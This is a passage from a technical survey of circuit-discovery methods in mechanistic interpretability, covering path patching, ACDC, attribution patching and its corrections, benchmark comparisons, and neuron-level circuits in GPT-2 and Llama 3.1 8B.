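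To test the whole circuit, they replaced every head outside it with its average output on sentences with three different names. The remaining heads kept 87% of the logit difference. But they left the MLPs in place, and the model fails at the task if all the MLPs after the first layer are removed. The 26 heads therefore explain how information moves between tokens, but not what the MLPs compute, which is also necessary for the task.

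Because the circuit relies on detecting the repeated name, a second mention of "Mary" should make the model prefer the wrong name more often. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised how often it did so from 0.7% to 23%, while an extra mention of "John" instead lowered the rate to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found this trick without the circuit, but the result confirmed a specific prediction.

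GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, but researchers still use the task as a test bed, for example in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026). It is now a poor test for AI systems that do interpretability research, because they may have memorized the answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 lists the main kinds of head and cites the published head numbers, though it wrongly credits the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research.

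### Automating the search

Finding the circuit by hand took many rounds of patching. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automated these rounds with an algorithm called ACDC. It treats the model as a graph whose edges are the connections between heads, MLPs, the input and the output. Starting at the output, ACDC tests each incoming edge by replacing the value it carries with the value from the corrupted prompt. If this barely changes the predictions, ACDC permanently deletes the edge. It then moves back to the remaining units and tests their incoming edges in the same way.

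"Barely" has a precise meaning. Let $G$ be the full model, $H$ the current circuit and $H'$ the circuit without the edge. ACDC deletes the edge if

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H') - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau,$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the KL divergence, measures how far the circuit's predicted probabilities are from the full model's. A higher threshold $\tau$ gives a smaller circuit.

On the indirect-object task, one ACDC run took eight minutes and returned nine heads, all among the 26 found by hand, but it missed the negative name movers. With a much lower threshold, ACDC found those too, but it also kept many heads that Wang and colleagues had not reported. The choice of measure mattered even more. Conmy and colleagues scored how well ACDC separated the edges of the hand-found circuit from all others across thresholds, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. ACDC scored 0.869 with KL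 divergence and 0.589 with the logit difference.

Such scores measure agreement with a circuit that people found by hand, which may be wrong. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, avoided this problem by training small transformers to implement circuits chosen in advance. On 16 of these models, ACDC clearly beat a rival method that learns which units to switch off. Earlier results had not settled which of the two was better. This is better evidence that ACDC can find real circuits, although the models are small and each does only one task.

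### From heads to single neurons

A neuron makes a simpler sender than a head. Its output is one number times a fixed direction, namely its row $w_i$ of the down-projection. Changing its activation from $a_i$ to the corrupted value $a_i'$ therefore changes the residual stream by $(a_i'-a_i)\,w_i$. Suppose the receiver is a neuron in a later layer, at the same token, that reads along the direction $r_j$. With everything between them held fixed, its input changes by

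$$\Delta z_j = (a_i' - a_i)\,\frac{r_j\cdot w_i}{s},$$

where $s$ is the normalisation denominator at its clean value. (The fixed parts of the normalisation step are included in $r_j$.)

If the sender's activation drops from 2.0 to 0.5 and the connection $r_j\cdot w_i/s$ is 0.4, the receiver's input falls by 0.6. Suppose the receiver is a ReLU neuron whose clean input was 0.5. Its new input is −0.1, so its activation falls from 0.5 to 0, and the fourth run passes this 0 to the rest of the network. The arrows of an attribution graph come from similar products of weights, but those products use a transcoder's learned directions, whereas $w_i$ and $r_j$ come from the original network.

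Neurons can't move information between tokens, so a path from a neuron at one token to a neuron at another has to pass through an attention head. Neurons also far outnumber attention heads. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons. These form over 600 million pairs across layers at each token, which is too many to patch one by one.

The best-known early case therefore used the simplest receiver, the logits. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) prompted GPT-2 small with sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which it should complete with a number above 32. They measured the total probability of valid end years minus that of invalid ones, which averaged 81.7%. In the corrupted prompts, the start year's last two digits were changed to 01. A component that normally boosts years after 32 then boosts years after 01, which makes its contribution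 easy to detect.

They treated each MLP as a single unit and found that the last four do most of the computation, using a start year that attention heads bring to the end of the sentence. Path patching also showed that MLP 8 mostly prepares information for later MLPs, while MLP 10 mostly writes the answer directly to the logits. Patching MLP 8's direct path to the logits lowered performance by 14%, but patching its paths through later MLPs lowered it by 39%. For MLP 10, the figures were 56% and 16%.

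Hanna and colleagues then patched the direct path from each of MLP 10's 3,072 neurons to the logits. For most neurons, this had almost no effect. No single neuron could compute "greater than" on its own, because its activation only scales a fixed pattern of increases and decreases in the years' logits, while the correct pattern changes shape with the start year. One of the ten most important neurons always favoured later years, and another lowered the logits of every year when the start year was near the end of the century. Together, the ten gave a rough version of "greater than", and the top 100 or 200 gave a sharper one.

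In this example, neuron-level patching explains precisely how a layer builds its answer, using neurons that are actual parts of the network, but the explanation is a sum of many partial patterns with no simple names. It also doesn't explain how the neurons get their activations, which would require patching from neuron to neuron. More recent work on neuron circuits, such as that of Arora and colleagues, still uses paired prompts and logit differences but chooses the neurons with gradient estimates.

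### What exact interventions leave open

Patching gives the exact effect of a change, but the effect can still mislead us about how the network works. The simplest reason is redundancy. Let

$$y = \min(a+b,\,1), \qquad a=b=1.$$

Removing $a$ leaves $y=\min(0+1,1)=1$, and removing $b$ also leaves 1. Removing both reduces $y$ to 0. Each input therefore appears to have no effect when tested alone, even though the two together are responsible for the whole output.

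Conmy and colleagues built this function into a one-layer transformer, as $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-a-b)$, and ran ACDC on it. When ACDC tests the first input, the output doesn't change, so it deletes that input. When it tests the other, the output falls to 0, so it keeps that one. Which input it keeps depends only on the order of testing. The resulting circuit is perfectly faithful, as with the two heads that could each produce the right verb. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe the same problem for a majority vote: if five identical voters decide the output, a circuit with any three of them gets a perfect score.

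Wang and colleagues' original, stricter completeness test catches such omissions. If the circuit contains only $b$, removing $b$ from both the circuit and the full model takes the circuit's output to 0 but leaves the model's at 1, which exposes the missing input. Their own circuit passed when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, the gap between the circuit and the full model reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit must therefore be missing something important, but the sets mixed heads from several classes, so it was hard to tell what.

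Intervening on part of a real network can also change what the other parts do. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, though they had expected the behaviour to collapse. Eight other heads had taken over much of the copying, and one of the negative name movers had started to help. They guessed that the cause was dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training and so favours networks with spares. This is worse than the redundancy in $\min(a+b,1)$, where $b$ does the same thing whether or not $a$ is present. Because the other heads compensate, the damage from an ablation understates how much the name movers contribute in normal use.

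Path patching partly avoids this problem because it holds the other heads at their clean values. The backups can't respond, so the measurement captures the name movers' full direct effect. But the backups stay almost undetectable until someone removes the name movers.

Another limit is that patching can only detect information that differs between the two prompts. GPT-2 small usually completes prompts like "The organization estimates that 50-" with another number. When Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues corrupted the input to head 6 of layer 5 with random noise, the probability of a number fell from 88.1% to 82.5%. When they instead patched in the head's activation from a prompt with a different number, the probability was 88.0%. The head probably detects that the text contains a number, but not which one. Both prompts contain a number, so the patch leaves that information intact.

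Both results are right, but they answer different questions, and a circuit is only meaningful together with the corrupted prompts used to find it. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on small transformers whose circuits they knew. It missed some units that depended only on the positions of tokens, which are the same in both prompts, until the researchers scrambled the position information as well. For the same reason, Wang and colleagues took their average activations from sentences with three different names. Averages over the original sentences would have preserved the fact that one name appears twice, which the circuit uses.

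Finally, patching can put the network into states that it never reaches in normal use. Random noise and zeros clearly carry this risk. Activations from a similar prompt reduce it, but they can still combine in unrealistic ways. When Wang and colleagues reversed only the position signal, the S-inhibition heads steered the name movers away from both the name "John" and the position of "Mary". No ordinary sentence of this kind produces both effects. The results fit a simple sum of the two signals, with an average error of 7% of the original logit difference, which suggests that the network was still working in its usual way. But this is an inference from the fit, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues note that nobody can be certain which kind of patching gives the truer picture without knowing the real mechanism.

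## How does attribution patching estimate those tests from gradients?

Exact patching needs a separate run of the network for every unit. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues point out in *AtP* (2024) that Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Patching them one at a time would take 2.7 billion runs. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, estimates the effect of every patch from two runs and one gradient calculation.

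### One gradient for every unit

Suppose unit $u$ has the activation $a_u$ on the clean prompt and $a'_u$ on the corrupted one. Exact patching measures the change

$$\Delta(u) = m(x;\,u\leftarrow a'_u) - m(x),$$

which is the effect $E(u)$ with its sign reversed. If the measure $m$ depended on the activation along a straight line, its slope at the clean value would be enough to calculate this change. Attribution patching assumes that it does:

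$$\hat\Delta(u) = (a'_u - a_u)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_u}\bigg|_{\text{clean}}.$$

Attribution patching uses a first-order Taylor expansion around the clean run. If a neuron's activation drops from 2.0 to 0.5 and the slope is 0.4, the estimate is −1.5 × 0.4 = −0.6. For a unit whose output is a vector, such as an attention head, we multiply each coordinate's change by its own slope and add the results.

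One backward pass gives the slopes for all units. Backpropagation starts from $m$ and moves back through the layers, calculating the gradient at each layer from the gradient at the next, so it calculates the gradient at every activation on the way to the first layer. The two forward passes give $a_u$ and $a'_u$, and each score then takes one multiplication.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the same approximation to connections. Let $z_u$ be what a sender $u$ adds to the residual stream and $h_v$ the input that a receiver $v$ reads from it. If we change only what $v$ receives from $u$, then $h_v$ changes by $z'_u - z_u$, so the estimated effect of the edge is

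$$\hat\Delta(u\to v) = (z'_u - z_u)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial h_v}\bigg|_{\text{clean}}.$$

The gradient at $h_v$ accounts for everything downstream of $v$, but not for paths from $u$ to the output that bypass $v$. The formula therefore estimates the effect of path patching a single direct connection. It still needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, whereas ACDC runs the network again for each edge it tests.

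Syed and colleagues found that edge attribution patching (EAP) recovered known circuits better than earlier methods, averaged over their tasks. But a circuit that includes most of the known components may still fail to reproduce the model's behavior. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), the smallest EAP circuit that contained 90% of the nodes in the hand-found indirect-object circuit had a faithfulness of 0%. The equivalent circuit for the greater-than task had a faithfulness of 51%. Missing a single edge can break a circuit. On a verb-agreement task, the edge that EAP missed was probably the one from the input to the first MLP.

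### When the slope is zero

A flat region shows most simply how the estimate can fail. Let

$$y=\min(a,1),\qquad a=2,\qquad a'=0.$$

Patching $a$ from 2 to 0 lowers $y$ from 1 to 0, so the true change is −1. But the slope at $a=2$ is 0, so attribution patching estimates the change as (0 − 2) × 0 = 0, even though the unit is responsible for the whole output.

Integrated gradients, a technique from 2017, avoids this by averaging the slope over the whole path from the clean value to the corrupted one:

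$$\Delta = (a'-a)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\Big(a+t(a'-a)\Big)\,dt.$$

The slope is 0 for the first half of the path, from 2 to 1, and 1 for the second half. The average slope is 0.5, so the estimate is −2 × 0.5 = −1, which is correct. In practice, a program samples the slope at a few points. With five points at 2, 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4, the average slope is 0.4 and the estimate is −0.8. More points bring the estimate closer to −1.

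In a network, the result depends on what moves along the path. If only one unit moves, the average approaches the exact effect as the number of steps grows, but every unit then needs its own set of runs, which loses most of the saving in compute. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) estimated that ten steps for every attention head would take about 25 GPU-days per task on a model with 8 billion parameters.

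EAP-IG, the method of *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, blends the input embeddings of the two prompts instead. It runs the network on $Z$ blends, usually five, and averages the gradients at each receiver:

$$\hat\Delta(u\to v) = (z'_u - z_u)\cdot\frac1Z\sum_{k=1}^{Z}\frac{\partial m}{\partial h_v}\bigg|_{x+\frac kZ(x'-x)}.$$

This takes only about $Z$ times as much compute as plain EAP, regardless of the number of edges. But every unit in the network changes along this path, so the average slope isn't quite the one for changing $u$ alone, and the formula is no longer exact for a single edge, even with infinitely many blends. A second version interpolates the activations inside the network, which multiplies the compute by the number of layers.

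The averaging still helps a lot. On the verb-agreement task, with circuits of about 250 edges, the circuits from EAP-IG and exact patching were both faithful. The plain EAP circuit had poor faithfulness, even though it overlapped more with the exact-patching circuit than the EAP-IG circuit did.

### Attention and cancelling effects

Attention has many flat regions. A head converts its query–key scores into attention weights with the softmax function, and once a position has nearly all the weight, a small change in its score barely changes that weight. Suppose a position's score is 6 above the level that would give it half the weight, and the corrupted prompt moves it to 2 below that level. Its weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119. The slope at the clean value is 0.0025, so the linear estimate of the change is −8 × 0.0025 = −0.02, while the true change is −0.88.

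Kramár and colleagues found that this happens in practice. In Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, many of the important units that attribution patching ranked too low were queries and keys whose patches caused large shifts in attention. Their correction recalculates the softmax exactly with the corrupted query or key, and uses the gradient only from the attention weights $A$ onwards:

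$$\hat\Delta = (A_{\text{patched}}-A_{\text{clean}})\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial A}\bigg|_{\text{clean}}.$$

For all queries and keys together, the extra work is less than two forward passes.

The second error they found comes from effects that cancel. Suppose a unit raises the measure by 1.0 directly but lowers it by 0.9 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by just 10%, at −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value. To prevent this, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer's output, and average the absolute values of the estimates. In a 12-layer network, blocking the unit's own layer gives 0, blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect gives 1.0, and the other ten passes give 0.01 each. Because the pass that blocks the unit's own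 layer contributes nothing, they divide the sum by 11 instead of 12, which gives a score of 1.10 / 11 = 0.10. The score matches the true effect exactly only because of the numbers in this example, but the unit is no longer ranked as if it had almost no effect.

Attribution patching with both corrections is called AtP*. Kramár and colleagues recommend using the estimates to rank units and then patching the top candidates exactly. This exposes inflated scores but never tests units that score near zero, so the corrections target scores that are too low. As a further check, they patch random subsets of the remaining units and compare the subsets that contain a given unit with those that don't. This gives a statistical upper limit on the largest effect the ranking could have missed.

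They recommend the plain method, without either correction, for estimating the effects of individual neurons averaged over many prompt pairs, because a neuron's activation, taken after the nonlinear function, doesn't feed straight into a softmax, and the cancellations tend to differ from one prompt to the next. This helps with finding neuron circuits, where the method's speed matters most.

### Errors further downstream

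Recalculating the softmax corrects only the first step after a query or key. Zhang and Wang argue that, for heads and neurons in general, most of the error arises later, as the change passes through the rest of the network. They add the next term of the Taylor expansion:

$$\hat\Delta_2 = \delta\cdot\nabla m + \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta,\qquad \delta=a'-a,$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives of $m$ and so describes how the gradient itself changes. $H$ would be far too large to calculate in full, but one extra backward pass gives the product $H\delta$, which is all the formula needs. The curvature of a neuron's own nonlinear function is no substitute, because it had almost no correlation (0.04) with the curvature of the network as a whole.

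On the indirect-object task in GPT-2, plain attribution patching's estimates for the five most important heads were off by an average of 18.1% of the range of true effects. Adding the second-order term reduced the error to 12.0%, and splitting the change into five smaller steps, each with its own correction, reduced it to 3.0%. One duplicate-token head ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

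A single correction can't fix the estimate for $\min(a,1)$, because the second derivative at $a=2$ is also 0. Only the version with several steps can detect the bend at $a=1$. Several steps also worked better on the indirect-object task in Pythia-410M, where a single correction overshot and raised the error from 22.3% to 47.5%, while five steps lowered it to 18.0%. On factual recall in Llama-3.1-8B, even five steps only reduced the error from 53.2% to 48.7%. For tasks like that, the estimates are a poor guide to the size of an effect, and the leading candidates still need exact patching.

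*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) uses exact patching for the few units that account for most of the error and adds a learned correction to the estimates for all the others. The correction is possible because a given unit's error is similar across prompts of the same task.

### RelP: gradients from a linearised model

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, kept the formula of attribution patching but replaced the gradient with another multiplier, $\rho_u$:

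$$\hat\Delta(u) = (a'_u-a_u)\cdot\rho_u.$$

The multiplier comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique that passes the output's score back through the layers so that the shares at each layer add up to the total. Each kind of layer has its own rule, which the software applies by running ordinary backpropagation while treating certain quantities as constants.

For normalisation, the rule holds the denominator fixed. Normalising a vector cancels any change in its length, so if we multiply each input coordinate by its ordinary gradient, the products add up to zero (apart from the effect of a tiny constant in the formula) and the total credit is lost. Holding the denominator fixed makes the step linear, which preserves the total credit.

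For nonlinear functions such as SiLU, the rule freezes the factor that multiplies the input. In the saturation example, $\min(2,1)=1$ is 2 × 0.5. With the 0.5 frozen, the estimated change in output when $a$ moves from 2 to 0 is −2 × 0.5 = −1, which is correct and needs no averaging along a path. But it is correct only because the corrupted value is 0. If that value were 1, the output wouldn't change, so the ordinary gradient would correctly give 0 while the frozen factor would wrongly give −0.5.

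The rule for attention freezes the attention weights, so queries and keys get no credit. Attribution graphs have the same gap. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list this rule but didn't apply it in their experiments.

The half rule applies to products, which occur in the MLPs of models such as Qwen and Gemma. Take $p\times q$ with $p=2$ and $q=3$. Multiplying each input by its gradient gives 2 × 3 = 6 for $p$ and 3 × 2 = 6 for $q$, a total of 12 for an output of 6. The half rule halves each score to 3, so the total matches the output. But setting $p$ to 0 would lower the output by 6, not 3. When two inputs are multiplied, scores that add up to the output can't also predict the effect of removing each input.

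Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with exact patching on 100 indirect-object prompts. Each cell shows the correlation for plain attribution patching, followed by the one for RelP:

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
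| Qwen2 7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

The gains for MLPs are large. In GPT-2 small, plain attribution patching's errors are most visible at the first MLP, whose input edge EAP probably missed. But in Qwen2 7B, the largest model, even RelP's correlations are only 0.55 to 0.62.

RelP's multipliers are the gradients of a linearised model, so researchers who use them to select units, as Arora and colleagues do with neurons, still have to test the resulting circuit on the original network. That test can show that the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour, but it can't recover a unit to which the linearised model gave no credit, and it doesn't check the individual arrows. So a method based on RelP explains the network in terms of its own units, but uses the linearised model to choose which ones to test.

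### Unpack: dividing credit without gradients

*Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) introduces Unpack, a method that needs one forward pass and no gradients or corrupted prompts. It starts from each component's direct contribution to the logit of the predicted token and traces that contribution back, step by step, to the earlier components responsible for it.

The method relies on the fact that attention and MLP layers both produce a weighted sum of vectors. In attention, the vectors are the "values" that a head copies from each position, and the weights are the attention weights. In an MLP, the vectors are the rows of the down-projection, and the weights are the neurons' activations. Unpack first divides the credit among the vectors that pushed the output in the relevant direction. It then divides each vector's credit among the earlier components that caused it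 to have so much weight. A neuron's input is a sum with one term per earlier component, so a component that supplied 3 of an input of 4 gets three quarters of that neuron's credit.

In attention, Unpack gives a third of the credit to the components that produced the query, a third to those that produced the key and a third to those that produced the value. It repeats the procedure until all the credit has reached the prompt's tokens.

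Dividing credit in proportion to each contribution becomes unstable when the contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 5 and −4, the total is 1 and the shares would be 500% and −400%. Unpack therefore keeps the denominator from falling below 0.8 times the sum of the absolute values, which is 7.2 here. The shares become 69% and −56%, which no longer add up to 100%.

On GPT-2 small, Unpack gave the most credit to the correct name in 97% of 100 indirect-object prompts, but in at most 21% when it followed only the keys. Unpack also found the main connections of the circuit that Wang and colleagues had identified by patching. For example, S-inhibition heads were typically the strongest influence on the name movers' queries. In five Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, the second mention of the repeated name got less credit for promoting that name than the first mention did,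 as expected if the second mention triggers the name's suppression.

Unlike RelP with frozen attention, this method can trace why a head attended to a position. But the equal division between query, key and value is a convention, and Chen and colleagues chose their preferred version after comparing six versions on the same task they used to evaluate it. They didn't test the full method on any other task. Patching is still needed to predict what the network would do if something changed because, as they point out, Unpack only describes what it did on one input.

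### How the methods rank

The most thorough comparison comes from Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark with four models and four kinds of task. It avoids judging a method by one circuit, since faithfulness depends on how large the circuit is allowed to be. Instead, each method produces circuits $C_k$ that keep a share $k$ of the edges, from 0.1% upwards, and the benchmark calculates two scores from their faithfulness $f$:

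$$\text{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk,\qquad \text{CMD}=\int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

The two scores can disagree because faithfulness can exceed 1. A circuit that leaves out the negative name movers may favour the right name more strongly than the full model does, which improves the first score (the circuit performance ratio) but worsens the second (the circuit–model distance, where lower is better). The second is the better guide for explaining what a model does. Mueller and colleagues also trained one small model to carry out a known indirect-object circuit, and they report how well each method separated that circuit's true edges from the others (0.5 is chance).

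| Method | GPT-2, indirect object | Qwen 2.5 0.5B, indirect object | Qwen 2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | Llama 3.1 8B, easy science questions | Known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.71 |
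| EAP-IG, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – | 0.74 |

EAP-IG with blended inputs did best on average across both scores and all tasks, although plain EAP was often close behind. Attribution patching of whole nodes did much worse than any version that scores edges, probably because keeping a node means keeping all of its outgoing edges.

The row for exact edge patching, which the other methods approximate, is surprising. Exact patching does best on GPT-2 but falls well behind on Qwen, and it does worse than random guessing on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this is partly because it is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples. More fundamentally, they point out that exact patching measures the effect of each edge while all the others are intact, whereas building a circuit means removing thousands of edges together.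 Exact patching can therefore miss redundant parts, such as the two inputs of $\min(a+b,1)$.

A better estimate of single effects therefore needn't produce a better circuit. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) reports state-of-the-art circuits from a method called GIM, but Zhang and Wang found GIM significantly less accurate than plain attribution patching at estimating the effects of single heads, on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. They left AtP* and RelP out of their comparison because those methods score units of a different size. GIM addresses a problem that arises when a head attends to several positions that carry the same information. Lowering one attention score moves the weight to the other positions, so the gradient is tiny even though the positions matter. To make up for this, GIM changes the backward pass through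 the softmax. It also freezes the normalisation and rescales the gradients.

Later entries improved on the benchmark's first results but didn't settle which method is best. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the same tasks with hidden test data. One team averaged the scores of several attribution methods and a learned mask, which raised the circuit performance ratio on GPT-2's indirect-object task from 1.85, for EAP-IG with blended inputs, to 2.43. Another team discarded edges whose scores changed sign between samples of the data and got some of the lowest circuit–model distances, including 0.01 for Qwen on the same task. But on multiple-choice questions with Llama 3.1, its distance was 0.45, against 0.09 for plain EAP. The entrants left many combinations of model and task untested.

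Researchers should be able to settle such cases with models whose circuits are known, because they can check the edges a method finds against the true ones. Gupta and colleagues built such models by training each transformer to imitate a simple program. During training, they swapped components' activations between inputs. They trained the model so that swapping the activation of a component that stood for a program step changed the output as it would in the program, and swapping any other component's activation left the output unchanged. On 16 of these models, EAP-IG did about as well as ACDC, with no statistically significant difference, while plain EAP did poorly. Gupta and colleagues found that the models had very small gradients, possibly because they had been trained until they matched their programs perfectly.

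These results don't fit well with the last column of the table, where plain EAP does fine and exact patching fails. This may be partly because that column comes from a single model. ACDC also differs from the exact patching in the table because it tests each edge with the previously deleted edges removed, which partly accounts for how edges work together.

Gupta and colleagues suggest that a method that can't find the circuit in such small models won't give faithful results in large ones. The results for plain EAP are some evidence against this, since it does badly on their models but gets a distance of only 0.01 on Llama 3.1 for both the indirect-object task and arithmetic. However, nobody knows Llama's true circuits, so the low distance shows only that the circuits EAP found reproduce the model's behaviour.

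## Can single neurons serve as the units of a circuit?

The circuits in that benchmark treat each MLP layer as a single unit, so they show which MLPs matter but not what happens inside them. Explaining an MLP requires smaller units, and neurons are the obvious candidates. Most researchers have avoided them because of polysemanticity. If one neuron responds to many concepts, and one concept involves many neurons, a circuit of neurons should be very large and hard to read. Arora and colleagues challenged the claim about size by finding neuron circuits about as small and as faithful as circuits of SAE features.

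They think neurons had looked bad partly because earlier comparisons were unfair. Work on SAE circuits had used the coordinates of the MLP's output as "neurons" instead of the MLP's actual neurons. Ameisen and colleagues had compared their transcoders with actual neurons, but chose them by activity instead of by estimated effect on the output.

### Before or after the down-projection

A vector has a privileged basis if the network's design gives its individual axes a special role. Neuron activations have one because of the nonlinear function. Suppose two ReLU neurons have inputs of 1 and −1, so their activations are (1, 0). Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees before the ReLU gives (1.41, 0), which the ReLU doesn't change. Rotating the activations by 45 degrees after the ReLU gives (0.71, 0.71) instead. Because the results differ, no adjustment to the surrounding matrices could make up for the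 rotation.

The MLP's output has no such axes. It is the sum

$$y = \sum_i a_i w_i,$$

where $a_i$ is a neuron's activation and $w_i$ is the direction it writes. Since later matrices can absorb any rotation of this sum, there is no particular reason for a concept to line up with one coordinate of $y$. A single active neuron also changes nearly all the coordinates at once, and in Llama 3.1 8B there are 4,096 of them. A circuit made of output coordinates has to keep a great many to preserve what one neuron contributes.

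Arora and colleagues hypothesize that neurons give smaller circuits because they form a privileged basis, and their attribution scores are consistent with this. The scores for neurons were more spread out and had more extreme values than those for output coordinates, so the top few accounted for more of the total. The most important neurons were also distributed across the model's layers, whereas the most important output coordinates were concentrated in the last two. But a privileged basis only makes it possible for concepts to line up with neurons, and experiments are needed to test whether they do.

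### Verb agreement with 200 neurons

The main experiment used verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Each pair of prompts had one plural and one singular subject, such as "The parents" (which needs "are") and "The parent" (which needs "is"). The prompts covered four sentence types, including harder ones with another noun before the verb, such as "The secretaries near the cars". The measure was the logit difference between the correct and incorrect verb forms.

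Arora and colleagues used integrated gradients to score every neuron on 300 pairs per type. They kept the highest-scoring neurons, set the others to their average activations, and measured faithfulness and completeness on 40 new pairs. They did the same with MLP outputs, attention outputs, the residual stream, and features from Llama Scope, a published set of SAEs. The SAE circuits could include the SAE's own error as a unit, which should have helped them.

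Neuron circuits were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates with similar scores, but still somewhat larger than the SAE circuits. This gap closed when Arora and colleagues replaced integrated gradients with RelP, which takes its gradients from a linearised model. About 200 neurons, counting a neuron again at each token where it appears, then gave almost perfect faithfulness and completeness. That is fewer than one in 2,000 of Llama 3.1 8B's 458,752 neurons.

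RelP seems to help most with small units such as neurons. When Arora and colleagues applied it to whole heads and MLPs in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, its average circuit–model distance on Llama 3.1 was 0.08, the same as for plain EAP.

Neurons still gave the smallest circuits when the scoring used single prompts without a corrupted partner, and when ablation set units to zero instead of their averages. In Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, neuron circuits were again much smaller than MLP-output circuits and close in size to SAE circuits. Using wider SAEs made little difference.

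Still, this is a narrow test. The measure compares two forms of the same verb, so anything that affects both forms equally cancels out. Neurons that make a verb more likely, whatever its form, can therefore be left out of the circuit without lowering its score. The test also removed only neurons and left all the attention heads working. The 200 neurons therefore account only for the MLPs' part in one grammatical distinction.

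The connections between neurons are far less sparse than the neurons themselves. Arora and colleagues took the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and estimated how much each one contributed to each later one. They kept the edges with the largest estimated contributions and dropped any neuron left with no incoming or no outgoing edges. The best method counted only direct effects by blocking gradients through the MLPs in between. It reached over 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 edges.

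The paper describes the circuit's roughly 100,000 edges as 10% of the candidates, but it also gives the number of candidates as up to 500,000, which would make them 20%. The 500,000 looks right, because 1,000 neurons form 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs. The 10% would be correct if the candidates included each pair in both directions, or if the circuit had about 50,000 edges. Either way, each neuron sends an average of 50 to 100 edges to others, which is too many to read as a diagram. The 80% is weak evidence about individual edges, because the ablation that Arora and colleagues define acts on neurons. The result mainly shows that selecting edges by their scores retains the right neurons.

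### From Dallas to Austin

The second test was based on a question that circuit tracing had made famous, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Arora and colleagues wrote 50 questions of this kind for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For each one, they summed the five highest logits and kept every neuron that contributed at least 0.5% of the total.

The Dallas question gave 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues read automatically generated descriptions of them and picked out 23 that seemed especially meaningful. These fell into six groups that matched the steps Anthropic had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku with a replacement model:

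| Group | Neurons | Examples of what the neurons respond to |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 2 | Mainly Houston; places in Texas |
| State | 6 | The word "state" in one or several languages; statehood |
| Capital | 6 | The word "capital"; Washington, D.C. |
| Texas | 2 | No details given |
| Say a capital | 4 | Contexts involving capitals |
| Say Austin | 3 | Words ending in "un" |

Each group was tested by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4 and checking the model's most likely answer. This changed the answer for every group except "state", and the changes fitted the groups' supposed roles. For instance, when the "Texas" neurons were suppressed, the model still named capitals, but those of other states, as one would expect if "Texas" is a separate intermediate step.

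Neuron 8079 in layer 23, part of the "say a capital" group, had a strong effect by itself. Its description mentions the word "is" in statements about state capitals. Arora and colleagues multiplied its activation by values between 0 and 2 on all 50 questions. For most of the questions, this switched the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas".

A follow-up, *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), used software to group the neurons for the same prompt and then set each group to zero, a milder change than multiplying by −4. The model normally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Removing the group that promotes the first word of a capital's name made it answer "Texas" with a probability of 93.4%. Removing the same group also changed the answer to another question from "Sacramento" to "California", so the group's role carried over between prompts. Removing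 a group for Dallas and Texas lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1% and "Atlanta" to 11.8%. But for 22 of the 25 groups tested on the Dallas question, removal left "Austin" at 94% or higher.

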